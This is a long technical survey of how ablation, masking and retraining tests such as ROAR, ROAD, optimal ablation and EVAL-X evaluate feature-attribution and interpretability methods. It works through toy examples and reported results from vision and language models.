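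Vision transformers are not immune when evaluators paint patches black. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly classified as containing a tumour. After they blacked out irrelevant regions, the model predicted "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. They measure such shifts by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after masking:

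bias = Σ p_c · ln(p_c / q_c)

Here q_c is the share of intact inputs that the model assigns to class c, p_c is the same share for masked inputs, and the sum runs over all classes. If a model predicts "tumour" and "healthy" equally often on intact scans but "healthy" 90% of the time on masked ones, the bias is 0.9·ln(1.8) + 0.1·ln(0.2), or about 0.37. The bias is zero if the split stays equal on masked scans.

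The measure misses errors that cancel out, such as equal numbers of scans switching in each direction. It can also count a justified change as bias, because a model should predict "healthy" more often if the masks cover the tumours. Sridhar and colleagues found that the shift persisted when they avoided masking the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be.

Their remedy leaves the network unchanged and corrects its outputs. They replace the raw class scores z with Wz + b, choosing W and b so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the original prediction on the intact one. On eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, this often reduced the bias more than retraining the model or changing its architecture did. Changing the fill value gave inconsistent results. The correction takes little compute, but any heatmap made with it explains the corrected model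 instead of the original.

### The constant that does the least damage

Li and Janson try to reduce spoofing by choosing the replacement value itself more carefully. Their method, *optimal ablation*, replaces a component with the constant that disturbs the output least on average:

a* = argmin over a of E[ L( M(x; A = a), M(x) ) ]

M(x) is the model's normal output on input x, and M(x; A = a) is its output with component A fixed at value a. L measures the difference between the two outputs, and E averages that difference over the task's inputs. Li and Janson find a* by gradient descent, usually starting from the component's mean.

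Two small cases show how this differs from the usual replacements. In the first, the output is simply a, which equals 1 on half of the inputs and 3 on the other half. In the second, the output is the absolute value of a, which equals −1 on half of the inputs and 1 on the other half. The table gives the average squared change in the output:

| Output | Zero | Mean | Value from a random input | Best constant |
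|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 (a* = 2) |
| absolute value of a | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 (a* = 1 or −1) |

In the first case, the best guess without information about the input is 2, so losing that information adds 1 to the error. Substituting zeros or random values adds more. In the second case, the output is 1 on every input, so losing the information should add no error. Substituting the mean of a still adds some, because that mean is zero, a value the variable never takes.

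The argument that optimal ablation isolates deletion starts from the fact that a constant carries no information about the input, so replacing a component's output with one makes the deletion complete. Every other total ablation also uses values chosen independently of the input, so its average damage is an average over constants and can't be lower than the damage from the best constant. Any additional damage from zeros, means or random values must therefore come from spoofing. Li and Janson accept that some spoofing may remain under optimal ablation, since every possible constant might mislead the model slightly.

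They measured the damage from ablating each attention head and each MLP (the other main kind of layer in a transformer) in GPT-2 small, using Wang and colleagues' task of completing a sentence with the right name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zeros, 33.0% as much as means and 17.7% as much as values from random prompts. If their argument is right, spoofing accounts for almost nine tenths of the typical damage from replacing a component with zeros in this task. Optimal ablation also came closest to ranking the components as replacement with values from matched prompts with different names did (rank correlation 0.907, against 0.590 for zeros and about 0.83 for means and random values).

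The choice of replacement also changed where a larger model, GPT-2 XL, seemed to recall facts. To find where a model recalls a fact, researchers remove the subject from a prompt like "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restore the original outputs of a few layers at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. Earlier researchers removed the subject by adding noise, while Li and Janson replaced it with a constant, which they fitted on 60% of the prompts and tested on the rest. The right answer had a probability of 30.6% on intact prompts, 12.3% with the noise and 8.7% with the constant, so the noise had probably left some information about the subject in place.

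Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with optimal ablation's constant, while no group of five layers recovered more than 20.2% with noise. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Optimal ablation thus showed much clearer differences between layers, but Li and Janson had no independent record of where the facts are stored to check this result against.

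Optimal ablation can also hide a component's role. If a head does the same thing on every prompt, such as making all names more likely, the fitted constant can have the same effect, and the head will seem unimportant. In a sufficiency test, the fitted constants may produce some of the performance that the researcher credits to the circuit. Circuits score much better with optimal ablation than with other replacements, and part of this gain could come from fitting the constants to the same score that the test reports. Testing on held-out prompts can't detect this problem if the constants help on every prompt.

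### The case for resampling

The developers of causal scrubbing make the strongest case for replacing the removed part with values from other inputs. Their procedure tests an explanation by swapping activations between inputs wherever the explanation implies that a swap should make no difference. They argue that using zeros or means takes the model out of distribution for no good reason, because the average of natural activations may not be a natural activation.

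They also argue that an unnatural value can push measured performance in either direction. Suppose setting a component to its mean happens to raise a model's numerical predictions. This ablation will seem to do harm on inputs where the predictions were already too high and to help where they were too low. Neither result shows whether the model uses the component.

Their last argument concerns backups. A model trained with *dropout*, which switches off random components during training, might normally use modules 1 and 2 but learn to use module 3 whenever module 2 is switched off. Setting module 2 to zero activates this backup, so performance hardly falls and module 2 seems unimportant. Replacing module 2's output with its value from another input doesn't activate the backup, because that value looks normal, so performance drops. The developers call this example somewhat unrealistic, but language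 models do contain backups, as Wang and colleagues found when they ablated the Name Mover Heads.

Li and Janson reply that a resampled value brings in information about the wrong input. A head that carries names may carry one from another prompt, and that wrong name may make the output worse, in addition to the effect of losing the right one.

A second problem is that a value can be natural by itself but unnatural in combination with the others. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's activations for one class fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Take the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r). Both points are natural, but the combination (r, r) is 1.41r from the origin, outside the disc. They also show that some swap of this kind produces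 a point outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes.

The effect of replacing one component includes its interactions with the others. For example, if y = a·b, lowering a from 3 to 1 lowers the output by 4 when b is 2 but has no effect when b is 0. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that these interaction effects grow with the distance between the original and replacement activations. The effects are negligible when the model is nearly linear between the two.

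The two sides are partly answering different questions. If an explanation implies that a component doesn't matter, any natural value should do equally well in its place, and resampling tests this directly. If the claim is that a component matters, damage that remains under the best constant is stronger evidence than damage from resampling, which may be caused by the wrong information in the resampled value. It therefore makes sense to choose the replacement least favourable to the claim.

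### Activations that the model never produces

Researchers also test what a part represents by replacing its activation with one from another input and checking whether the answer changes as predicted. If the replacement creates an unnatural activation, the model can produce the predicted answer by a route it never normally uses, and the result then seems to confirm the explanation.

Grant and colleagues found unnatural activations in all three common methods they examined. Many are harmless because they differ from natural activations only in directions that don't affect later layers. To show a harmful case, they built a small network with three hidden units that classifies inputs as A or B. The third unit is inactive on every natural input. They added the average difference between the two classes to the activations of class B, which should change the answer from B to A. The answer changed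 to A for both examples of class B, but in one of them the entire score came from the third unit.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a version of this problem that affects *subspace patching*, where a researcher replaces an activation only along one direction. Their toy network turns a number x into three hidden values (x, 0, x) and computes

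y = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3

so the output is x. The third value carries the signal. The first changes with x but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose we now patch the network along the direction halfway between h1 and h2, running it on x = 1 and taking the replacement from x = 5. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, exactly as it would be for x = 5. The patch produces this output because the variation in h1 switches on h2, which the network never activates on its own, while h3 keeps its old value. The result is therefore misleading evidence that the direction carries x.

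The same thing happened in GPT-2 small. Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to find a direction in the layer 8 MLP that would make the model behave as if the two names had swapped places in the sentence. They measured how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name:

| What they patched | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% |
| The direction they found | 46.7% |
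| That direction without the part that later layers can't read | 13.5% |

A direction within a layer seemed important even though patching the whole layer did nothing useful. The result also held on test sentences with new names, places and templates, so held-out data did not expose the error. For comparison, Makelov and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Its effect was 140.7%, and it stayed at 127.5% when they removed the part that the Name Mover Heads can't read. They conclude that this direction does carry the position of the names.

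Makelov and colleagues expect such illusions in many MLP layers, but Wu and colleagues dispute this in a reply. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between misleading and genuine directions in their toy network depends on the choice of coordinates, since rotating the hidden layer can make the misleading direction the genuine one. They argue that this is harder in a real model, where the rotation would have to mix separate components.

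In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers could detect the problem. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion weights. The pathways were inactive on every prompt in the study, and Liu and Chen could switch them off to see which interventions had depended on them.

Measuring how far the new activation lies from natural ones can be a misleading check. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", this distance did worse than chance at identifying successes that depended on a planted pathway. The activations behind those successes tended to be closer to natural ones than the activations behind genuine successes.

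A check on later layers worked better. Liu and Chen restricted each neuron in those layers to the range of values it takes on natural prompts with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. When the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their natural range, this check ranked a wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one 82% to 100% of the time, where chance is 50%. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the figure fell to between 39% and 70% in the three larger models.

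In the original models, with nothing planted, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on neurons outside their natural range. But when Liu and Chen prevented a search from using the main directions of variation, about 30% of its successes on one grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B depended on such neurons. These figures may be too low, because the same check caught at most 2.6% of planted cases in which each neuron stayed within its range.

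### Damage that later layers repair

An ablation test can make a part look less important than it is if other parts compensate for its removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so a model can develop this ability without having parts removed during training.

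Researchers call this *self-repair*, and it can be measured because each head adds directly to the score of the next word. If a head adds 2 to the score of the right word but ablating it lowers that score by only 0.5, the rest of the model has made up 1.5. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) compares these two quantities for every head in Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion weights, over a million tokens of text, using replacement values from other inputs. The model compensated for many heads, but imperfectly, so ablating them still did some damage. Self-repair occurred even for heads in the last layer, which have no later attention or MLP layers to compensate for them.

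Resampling therefore doesn't prevent compensation, although it avoids the backup in the dropout example. A small drop after an ablation can mean that the model never used the part or that another part compensated for it. Measuring the part's direct contribution before the ablation helps distinguish these explanations.

### A procedure for choosing and checking replacements

1. **Use at least two replacements that fail in different ways.** For an image, these could be a flat colour and a blur, or dropped patches if the model allows it. For an internal component, they could be the best constant and a value from a random input.
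2. **Measure the shift that each one causes.** For images, mask random regions and record how many predictions change and whether they drift towards particular classes. For internal components, restrict later neurons to their natural ranges and see how much of the effect disappears.
3. **Apply the same replacement to a control region.** It should match the tested region in size but should not matter if the explanation is right. Then compare the two drops.

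Suppose a classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.90, and a heatmap highlights the snout. The control is a patch of background of the same size, and the results are as follows:

| Replacement | Probability without the snout | Probability without the background patch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Blur | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

If the researcher used only black pixels, they would report a drop of 0.65 from removing the snout. But blacking out the background causes a drop of 0.50, so most of the effect probably has nothing to do with the snout. Removing the snout still causes a larger drop than removing the background under both replacements, which supports the heatmap. The differences between these drops are only rough estimates of the snout's importance, because the damage from black pixels and the loss of information may not add up, and the blur may have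 left part of the snout recognisable.

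## Retrain the model after removal

Blurs, averages and fitted constants are meant to provide a replacement value that a trained network can handle. Researchers can instead keep a crude replacement, such as a flat colour, and train a new network on images that already contain it. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced the standard version of this method, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain).

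### The procedure and the reason for it

ROAR tests an attribution method on a whole dataset:

1. Train a network on the original images.
2. Use the attribution method to score every pixel of every image, in the test set as well as the training set.
3. In each image, replace the top-ranked pixels (10% of them, say) with the dataset's average colour.
4. Train a new network of the same design, from random starting weights, on the altered training images. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
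5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with larger shares of the pixels, training several networks for each share to average out luck.
6. Do the same with a random ranking and compare the accuracies.

The method does well if accuracy falls further than it does with the random ranking.

A network trained on images with grey patches learns to ignore the patches. Jain and colleagues' ResNet-50 had not been trained on images with black squares, and the squares pushed it towards answers such as "crossword puzzle". If accuracy is still low after retraining, the removed pixels probably held information that the remaining ones lack.

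### A toy test with a known answer

Hooker and colleagues first tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 features:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10, with y = 1 if z > 0 and y = 0 otherwise

The number z determines the label y. All 16 features share the noise η, and each also has its own noise ε. The entries of a and d are fixed random numbers, but only the first four in a are nonzero, so only four features contain information about the label.

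Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the worst ranking looked like a good one. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all 12 (75% of the features) were gone. They concluded that a completely wrong ranking can pass a test that doesn't retrain the model.

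The formula allows another reading. The 12 features carry no signal, but they do carry η, and a linear model can use them to subtract η from the four features that matter. Three features are enough to see this:

x1 = z + η, x2 = z + 2η, x3 = η

Suppose the trained model computes x1 − x3, which equals z. This model depends on x3, even though x3 alone is useless for predicting the label. Setting x3 to its average of zero leaves z + η, which has the same sign as z only 75% of the time if z and η follow the same bell curve around zero. A retrained model can compute 2·x1 − x2, which also equals z, and get every label right. Ablation without retraining therefore correctly shows that the first model depends on x3, and ROAR correctly shows that a retrained model can predict the label just as well without it. Least squares gives weight to the uninformative features in the 16-feature version for the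 same reason, so the "worst" ranking, though wrong about which features are informative, was partly right about which ones the model uses.

### Worse than random on photographs

The main study used ResNet-50 and three sets of photographs: ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101. Hooker and colleagues evaluated 18 ways of ranking pixels. For each ranking and each set of photographs, they made five datasets with different amounts of the top-ranked pixels removed, and five more with only the top-ranked pixels kept. They trained five networks on each of the resulting 540 datasets, or 2,700 networks in all.

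Random removal gave the clearest argument for retraining. ResNet-50 classifies 76.68% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly. With a random 90% of the pixels replaced, the original network's accuracy was 0.5%, while a retrained network reached 63.53%. Retraining recovered 63 of the 76 points lost, so most of the drop occurred because the original network handled the altered images poorly, not because information was missing.

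Two of the study's baselines, the random ranking and a Sobel filter, ignore the network. The Sobel filter ranks pixels by how sharply brightness changes around them. A method that explains the network should beat both. With 90% of ImageNet pixels removed, the retrained accuracy was 66.75% for plain gradients, 68.20% for integrated gradients and 70.38% for guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. All three did worse than random removal, which lowered accuracy more, and the same happened on the other two datasets.

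Two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better. The first squares the slopes from several noisy copies of the image before averaging them, and the second takes their variance. Applied to plain gradients, they lowered ImageNet accuracy to about 11% and 10%, respectively. They may do better partly because they tend to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove scattered pixels.

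### Keeping the top pixels instead

Hooker and colleagues also ran the reverse test, *keep and retrain*, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest. In this test, a good method preserves accuracy. The table shows the results for Food 101 when only a tenth of the pixels remain. Accuracy on the unmodified pictures is 84.54%.

| Ranking | Keep and retrain: highest-ranked 10% left | ROAR: lowest-ranked 10% left |
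|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.13% | 68.37% |
| Sobel filter | 69.08% | 69.58% |
| Gradients | 78.82% | 78.36% |
| Guided backpropagation | 77.31% | 75.69% |
| Integrated gradients | 82.35% | 80.87% |
| SmoothGrad | 83.30% | 83.14% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 73.05% | 8.34% |
| VarGrad | 74.24% | 15.69% |

Hooker and colleagues say that keep and retrain distinguishes poorly between methods. Its results here span only 15 points, against 75 for ROAR. A retrained network does fairly well with almost any tenth of the pixels, so even a bad ranking can't score very low. Keep and retrain is also easier to do well on, because a method only has to preserve some useful pixels, rather than find nearly all of them as it must to ruin a retrained network under ROAR.

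The same table makes the verdict "worse than random" look doubtful. The top-ranked tenth of pixels under integrated gradients supports 82% accuracy, 14 points more than a random tenth, but the bottom-ranked tenth supports almost as much. The method seems to place informative pixels at both ends of its ranking, and the ones at the bottom worsen its ROAR score.

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin et al., 2025) attributes this to the sign of the scores. Many methods give negative scores to pixels that are evidence for another class. These pixels rank last, so ROAR leaves them in, although they may be very informative. In a handwritten 7, for example, the strokes with negative scores can form a 1. After ROAR removes the strokes that support "7", the remaining 1 is still labelled 7, and a new network can learn to associate the two.

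Removal can even make a useless feature informative, as in this example adapted from *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021). Suppose the word "and" appears in half of all positive reviews and half of all negative ones, but a method ranks it highly only in the positive ones. After ROAR deletes it from the positive reviews, "and" occurs only in negative ones. A rule that calls a review negative if it contains "and", and positive otherwise, is then right 75% of the time, up from 50%.

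If signs are the problem, removing them by squaring the scores before ranking should help. Hooker and colleagues found that this made all three basic methods slightly better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad achieved much larger gains, so signs explain only part of the difference.

Cai and colleagues repeated both tests on three smaller image datasets, removing 90% of the pixels. Under ROAR, gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients again did worse than random. Keep and retrain separated them better than Hooker and colleagues' verdict suggests. On STL-10, accuracy was 60.19% for random pixels, 60.42% for gradients, 62.71% for SmoothGrad and 71.99% for integrated gradients. Cai and colleagues think the original comparison exaggerated ROAR's power to separate methods because it mixed methods that keep signs with methods that discard them.

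Cai and colleagues also support keep and retrain by noting that it ranked integrated gradients first, as theory predicts. This support is weak because they filled the removed pixels with the same baseline value that integrated gradients uses to compute its scores, and a test that wrongly favoured the method would also have ranked it first.

### A new network can use other evidence

A more basic objection is that the heatmap explains the original network, not the retrained one. Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy falls, the original network still very likely used the removed pixels. They accept that stable accuracy is ambiguous, because the removed pixels may have been unimportant or the remaining pixels may contain the same information.

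*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) shows how this ambiguity can lead to the wrong verdict. Suppose that x1 and x2 predict the label equally well and that the original model uses only x1. A correct attribution ranks x1 first. After x1 is removed, a new model learns to use x2 and is just as accurate, so ROAR gives the correct attribution a poor score. The example also weakens Hooker and colleagues' reply. If a method wrongly marked both features as important, removing them would destroy the new model's accuracy, and the method would score better than the correct one.

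Hooker and colleagues suggest testing many levels of removal and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy when the last copy of the information is removed. But a correct attribution gives x2 a score of zero, so x2 may be among the last features removed, and by then a drop is weak evidence about the ranking. The 63.53% accuracy from a random tenth of the pixels shows that photographs contain a lot of duplicated information.

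Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, question the original case for retraining. Hooker and colleagues argued that without retraining, nobody can tell whether accuracy fell because information was lost or because the inputs were unlike the training data. Hase and colleagues reply that for a given trained network, the output changed because somebody replaced the features. A network trained on inputs with those replacements would be a different network.

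They still object to strange inputs, for another reason. Suppose a language model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and a researcher then tests it by replacing the word with a mask symbol. The model never saw that symbol during this training, so its output depends largely on earlier training, random starting weights and settings. An explanation based on that output would partly reflect these factors, when people expect it to reflect what the model learned from the data.

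ROAR needs attribution scores for every training image and many rounds of training, so researchers have mostly used it at small scale, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The same taxonomy still counts it among the more defensible tests of faithfulness. Cai and colleagues propose a version of keep and retrain that starts from the original network and updates only its last layer. With 10% of the data and 10% of the training rounds, it runs about 100 times faster. It also stays closer to the network under study, because the earlier layers don't change. Integrated gradients failed this test on an ImageNet transformer, where it was nearly indistinguishable from a random ranking.

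### Ranking again after every removal

Madsen, Meade and colleagues address duplicated information with *Recursive ROAR*, which they designed for text. They mask the top 10% of the words, train a new model, use it to compute new scores, mask another 10%, and repeat until every word is masked. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", masking "great" leaves "liked", which still reveals the sentiment. A faithful method should rank "liked" highly in the next round, so that it is masked too.

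On Hooker and colleagues' toy data, with features ranked by the linear model's weights, recursive ROAR matched the ideal removal order and ordinary ROAR did worse. When the task was to detect diabetes from hospital records averaging over 2,000 words, gradients beat random masking only under recursive ROAR.

Madsen and colleagues summarise each result as a ratio:

score = (area between the random curve and the method's curve) / (area between the random curve and the accuracy with everything masked)

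A score of 0% means no better than random, and 100% means that performance drops to its lowest level immediately. No method was best across all eight datasets and both kinds of model. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, integrated gradients scored −13.9% with an older recurrent network and 56.7% with the transformer RoBERTa. A ranking of methods from one model is therefore a poor guide to how they will rank on another.

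Recursion doesn't remove all duplicates, because two words with the same information can fall into different steps. Removing one word at a time would work better but requires retraining the model for every word. Recursion also strengthens the objection about different networks, since every score after the first step describes a retrained model. In the example with x1 and x2, a method gets credit for finding x1 in the first model and x2 in the next. This is evidence that the method works on models of this kind, and Madsen and colleagues accept that their test evaluates an architecture rather than one trained model.

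### Training once on random masks

Training the model once on randomly masked inputs can replace the repeated retraining. The masks don't depend on any attribution method, so the same model can test every method, and it can't learn the pattern that one method's removals leave behind.

Hase and colleagues added a masked copy of each example to the training data, with each copy keeping between 5% and 50% of the words. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six text datasets. If the developers deploy this model, they are deploying the same model that was tested.

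Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, take the same approach with RoBERTa. They leave half of each training batch intact and mask the other half at rates from 0% to 100%. Across 16 datasets, this didn't reduce accuracy on intact text. With every word masked, a model with ordinary training did worse than always guessing the most common class, while models trained this way matched that baseline. In a statistical test of the models' internal activations, masked text consistently looked like ordinary input only after the new training.

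However, training the model to handle masks doesn't make the test independent of the method. On film-review sentences, gradients scored 40%, leave-one-out 171% and a search for the most damaging order of masking 187%. Scores can exceed 100% because a method that separates positive from negative evidence can push the model towards the wrong answer. Madsen and colleagues expected masking methods to do well on a model that handles masks properly, but leave-one-out and the search also measure the same quantity as the test.

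*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) adds a limit on how much the test removes. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with up to a fixed share randomly masked. The test then removes a random part of the top-ranked features, up to the same share of the input, so its inputs resemble those used in fine-tuning.

The F-Fidelity paper compares its test with others by replacing 0%, 20%, 40% and so on up to 100% of each heatmap with noise. A good test should rank the cleanest heatmaps first. This assumes that the original heatmaps were good, since noise can't do much harm to a bad one. The heatmaps came from SmoothGrad-Squared and Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions. In the table, 1 means the test recovered the right order and −1 means it reversed the order.

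| Dataset and heatmap | Ordinary removal | ROAR | Partial removal, no fine-tuning | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ROAR almost completely reversed the order for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100. Zheng and colleagues attribute the reversal to information leaking through the removed regions and to possible problems in training. Partial removal without fine-tuning did as well as F-Fidelity in three of the four cases. Much of the improvement therefore came from removing less.

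A single model trained with random masks seems able to replace many separately trained ones, at least on small problems. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) compares such a model with 2,048 separately trained ones, one for each possible subset of the 11 features in an artificial dataset. The single model gave slightly lower scores but preserved the overall pattern among the methods.

### What the data contain and what the model uses

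ROAR measures how much a new network can still learn about the label after the removal. If the new network relies on different features from the original, which training doesn't rule out, the result doesn't show what the original used. In Jain and colleagues' experiment with a vision transformer, even heatmaps from an otherwise identical network trained from different starting weights did worse than the original network's own.

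Researchers still use ROAR to support claims about the original model. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that removing the half of the pixels its method ranked highest and then retraining cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 30%, lower than for any other method it tested. It concludes that its method best identifies the features essential to the model's decisions. The result supports the narrower claim that those pixels hold a lot of information about the label that a new network can't recover from the remaining pixels.

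The narrower claim is sometimes the useful one. A hospital that wants to know which measurements it could stop collecting should retrain, because it would also train a new model on the reduced data. If it wants to know why its current model flagged a patient, it needs to run the ablation on that model, with a replacement the model handles well. Sometimes a model can handle the replacement without extra training. Jain and colleagues trained a vision transformer with half of the patches missing and found that it responded to dropped patches much as the original did, so they could run the test on the original.

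## Check whether the shape of the removed region decides the score

Retraining keeps unfamiliar grey patches from lowering the network's accuracy, but the network can also learn to infer the answer from the patches. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is in the left or right half of a picture, and an attribution method correctly marks the object. ROAR paints the object grey and trains a new network, which only has to locate the grey patch. Accuracy stays at 100%, so ROAR gives a perfect heatmap the worst possible score.

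Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe *mask leakage*, in which the shape of the removed region reveals information about the correct answer. The *mask* is the record of which pixels the evaluator removed. In keep and retrain, where high accuracy counts in a method's favor, leakage can give a worthless method a high score. In their example, a method that hides the top of every picture in one class and the bottom of every picture in the other would score perfectly, because the position of the hidden region identifies the class.

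### How much the mask reveals

Rong and colleagues use *mutual information* to separate what the mask reveals from what the remaining pixels reveal. I(A; B) is the average number of bits that knowing A reveals about B, and I(A; B | D) is the number it reveals to someone who already knows D. With C for the class, M for the mask and x′ for the altered image,

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

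The left side is the total information the altered image contains about the class, and it limits how accurate a retrained network can be. With two equally common classes, the best possible accuracy is 50% at 0 bits, between 75% and 89% at half a bit, and 100% at 1 bit.

The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixels add beyond the mask, which is what ROAR should measure. The second is the information in the mask alone. The third is the information the mask would still add once the altered image is known. The formula subtracts this term because the altered image doesn't contain that information.

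In the left-or-right task, the mask reveals the class completely, so the first term is 0 and the second is 1 bit. Grey paint makes the mask visible in the image, so the third term is also 0. The total is 1 bit, and the retrained network can be right every time. If the evaluator filled the hole so well that nobody could tell where it was, the third term would be 1 bit, the total would be 0, and accuracy would fall to 50%, as it should.

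Rong and colleagues measured leakage by training a network on masks alone, without any pixel colours. They made the masks for images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With masks produced by integrated gradients combined with SmoothGrad, accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the intact photographs. Another small network learned to distinguish painted pixels from original ones almost without error, so a retrained network could presumably detect the masks too.

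*Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) reports a similar effect in logic tasks, where the relevant inputs are known. Masks from common attribution methods made irrelevant inputs informative, most consistently in tasks built on XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true).

### ROAD hides the outline and skips retraining

Rong and colleagues' remedy is *ROAD* (RemOve And Debias). It fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

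pixel = 1/6 · (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + 1/12 · (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)

When some neighbours are missing too, ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't recognise the filled pixels as exact averages. ROAD tests the original network on the filled images without retraining, so no network can learn from the masks.

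Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by removing the top-ranked pixels first, then ranked them again by removing the bottom-ranked pixels first. They did this with and without retraining, on CIFAR-10 and on the larger photographs of Food 101. The table shows the rank correlations between the results:

| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, flat colour | CIFAR-10, neighbour average | Food 101, flat colour | Food 101, neighbour average |
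|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top first and bottom first, both retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Top first and bottom first, neither retrained | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| Retrained and not retrained, top first | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Retrained and not retrained, bottom first | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The last two rows support skipping retraining, which barely changes the ranking once the removed pixels are filled in well. Skipping it cut the time to evaluate one method on CIFAR-10 from 3,903 seconds with ROAR to 33 seconds with ROAD.

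The second row compares the two removal orders under ROAD itself, and their agreement disappeared on Food 101. Rong and colleagues point out that the methods' curves were often very close on this dataset, so small differences could change the ranking. They also note that perfect agreement may not be desirable, because one method may be better at finding important pixels and another at finding unimportant ones.

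The ranking of integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, whose masks alone had allowed almost 80% accuracy, depended on how the removed pixels were filled. With flat colour and retraining, it ranked last among four variants of integrated gradients when the top pixels were removed first, and best when the bottom pixels were removed first. With neighbour averages, it ranked best in both orders. After the top half of its pixels was removed, retrained accuracy was 75.0% with flat colour and 67.5% with neighbour averages, probably because the network retrained on flat colour had been using the mask.

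Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* that neighbour averages suit images but not text or tables. Their own test shifts each image in the direction opposite to its attribution scores, rather than removing whole pixels, and then retrains. The shift still leaves traces from which a new network can learn the class, so a test can reveal the class even without a mask. Park and colleagues therefore have to clean the images with a generative model before retraining.

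### Explanations that encode the answer

The same leak can occur inside attribution methods that train their own networks. L2X jointly trains a selector, which picks a few features of each input, and a predictor, which names the class from those features alone. *Have We Learned to Explain?* reports that L2X classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel. One pixel's value gives very little information about a digit. The selector had identified the digit itself and encoded the answer in the pixel's *position*, much as if it had picked one spot for every 3 and another for every 7.

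The same paper proposes a test for this, *EVAL-X*. It trains one evaluator on random masks that hide each feature half the time, so the evaluator can't learn to infer the label from which features are hidden. Under EVAL-X, the accuracy from the single pixels L2X selected fell to 11.4%, close to chance for ten digits. The accuracy for REAL-X, a method that also trains its predictor on random masks, fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%.

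EVAL-X can't detect every kind of encoding, because a method can also leak the answer by selecting one-sided evidence. Suppose there are two classes and two clues, and each clue independently points to the right class 70% of the time. An evaluator that sees both clues is right 70% of the time, because it has to guess when they disagree. Now suppose a method with access to the true label shows the evaluator only one clue, and picks a correct one whenever it can. The evaluator is then wrong only when both clues are wrong, which happens 9% of the time, so its accuracy rises to 91% even though it sees less evidence. The clue's position reveals nothing about the label here, so training on random masks doesn't help.

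In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) prove that this can happen when methods that explain one class at a time, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, receive the true label. Using the model's predicted label instead stops the inflation on average, but individual explanations can still mislead. In the example, when the clues disagree and the model guesses, the method shows only the clue that supports the guess. That clue alone implies a probability of 70%, but the two together imply only 50%. In the paper's medical illustration, a patient's notes imply a 55% chance of returning to hospital, but the chance may appear to be 80% if the explanation leaves out "denies" from "denies chest pain".

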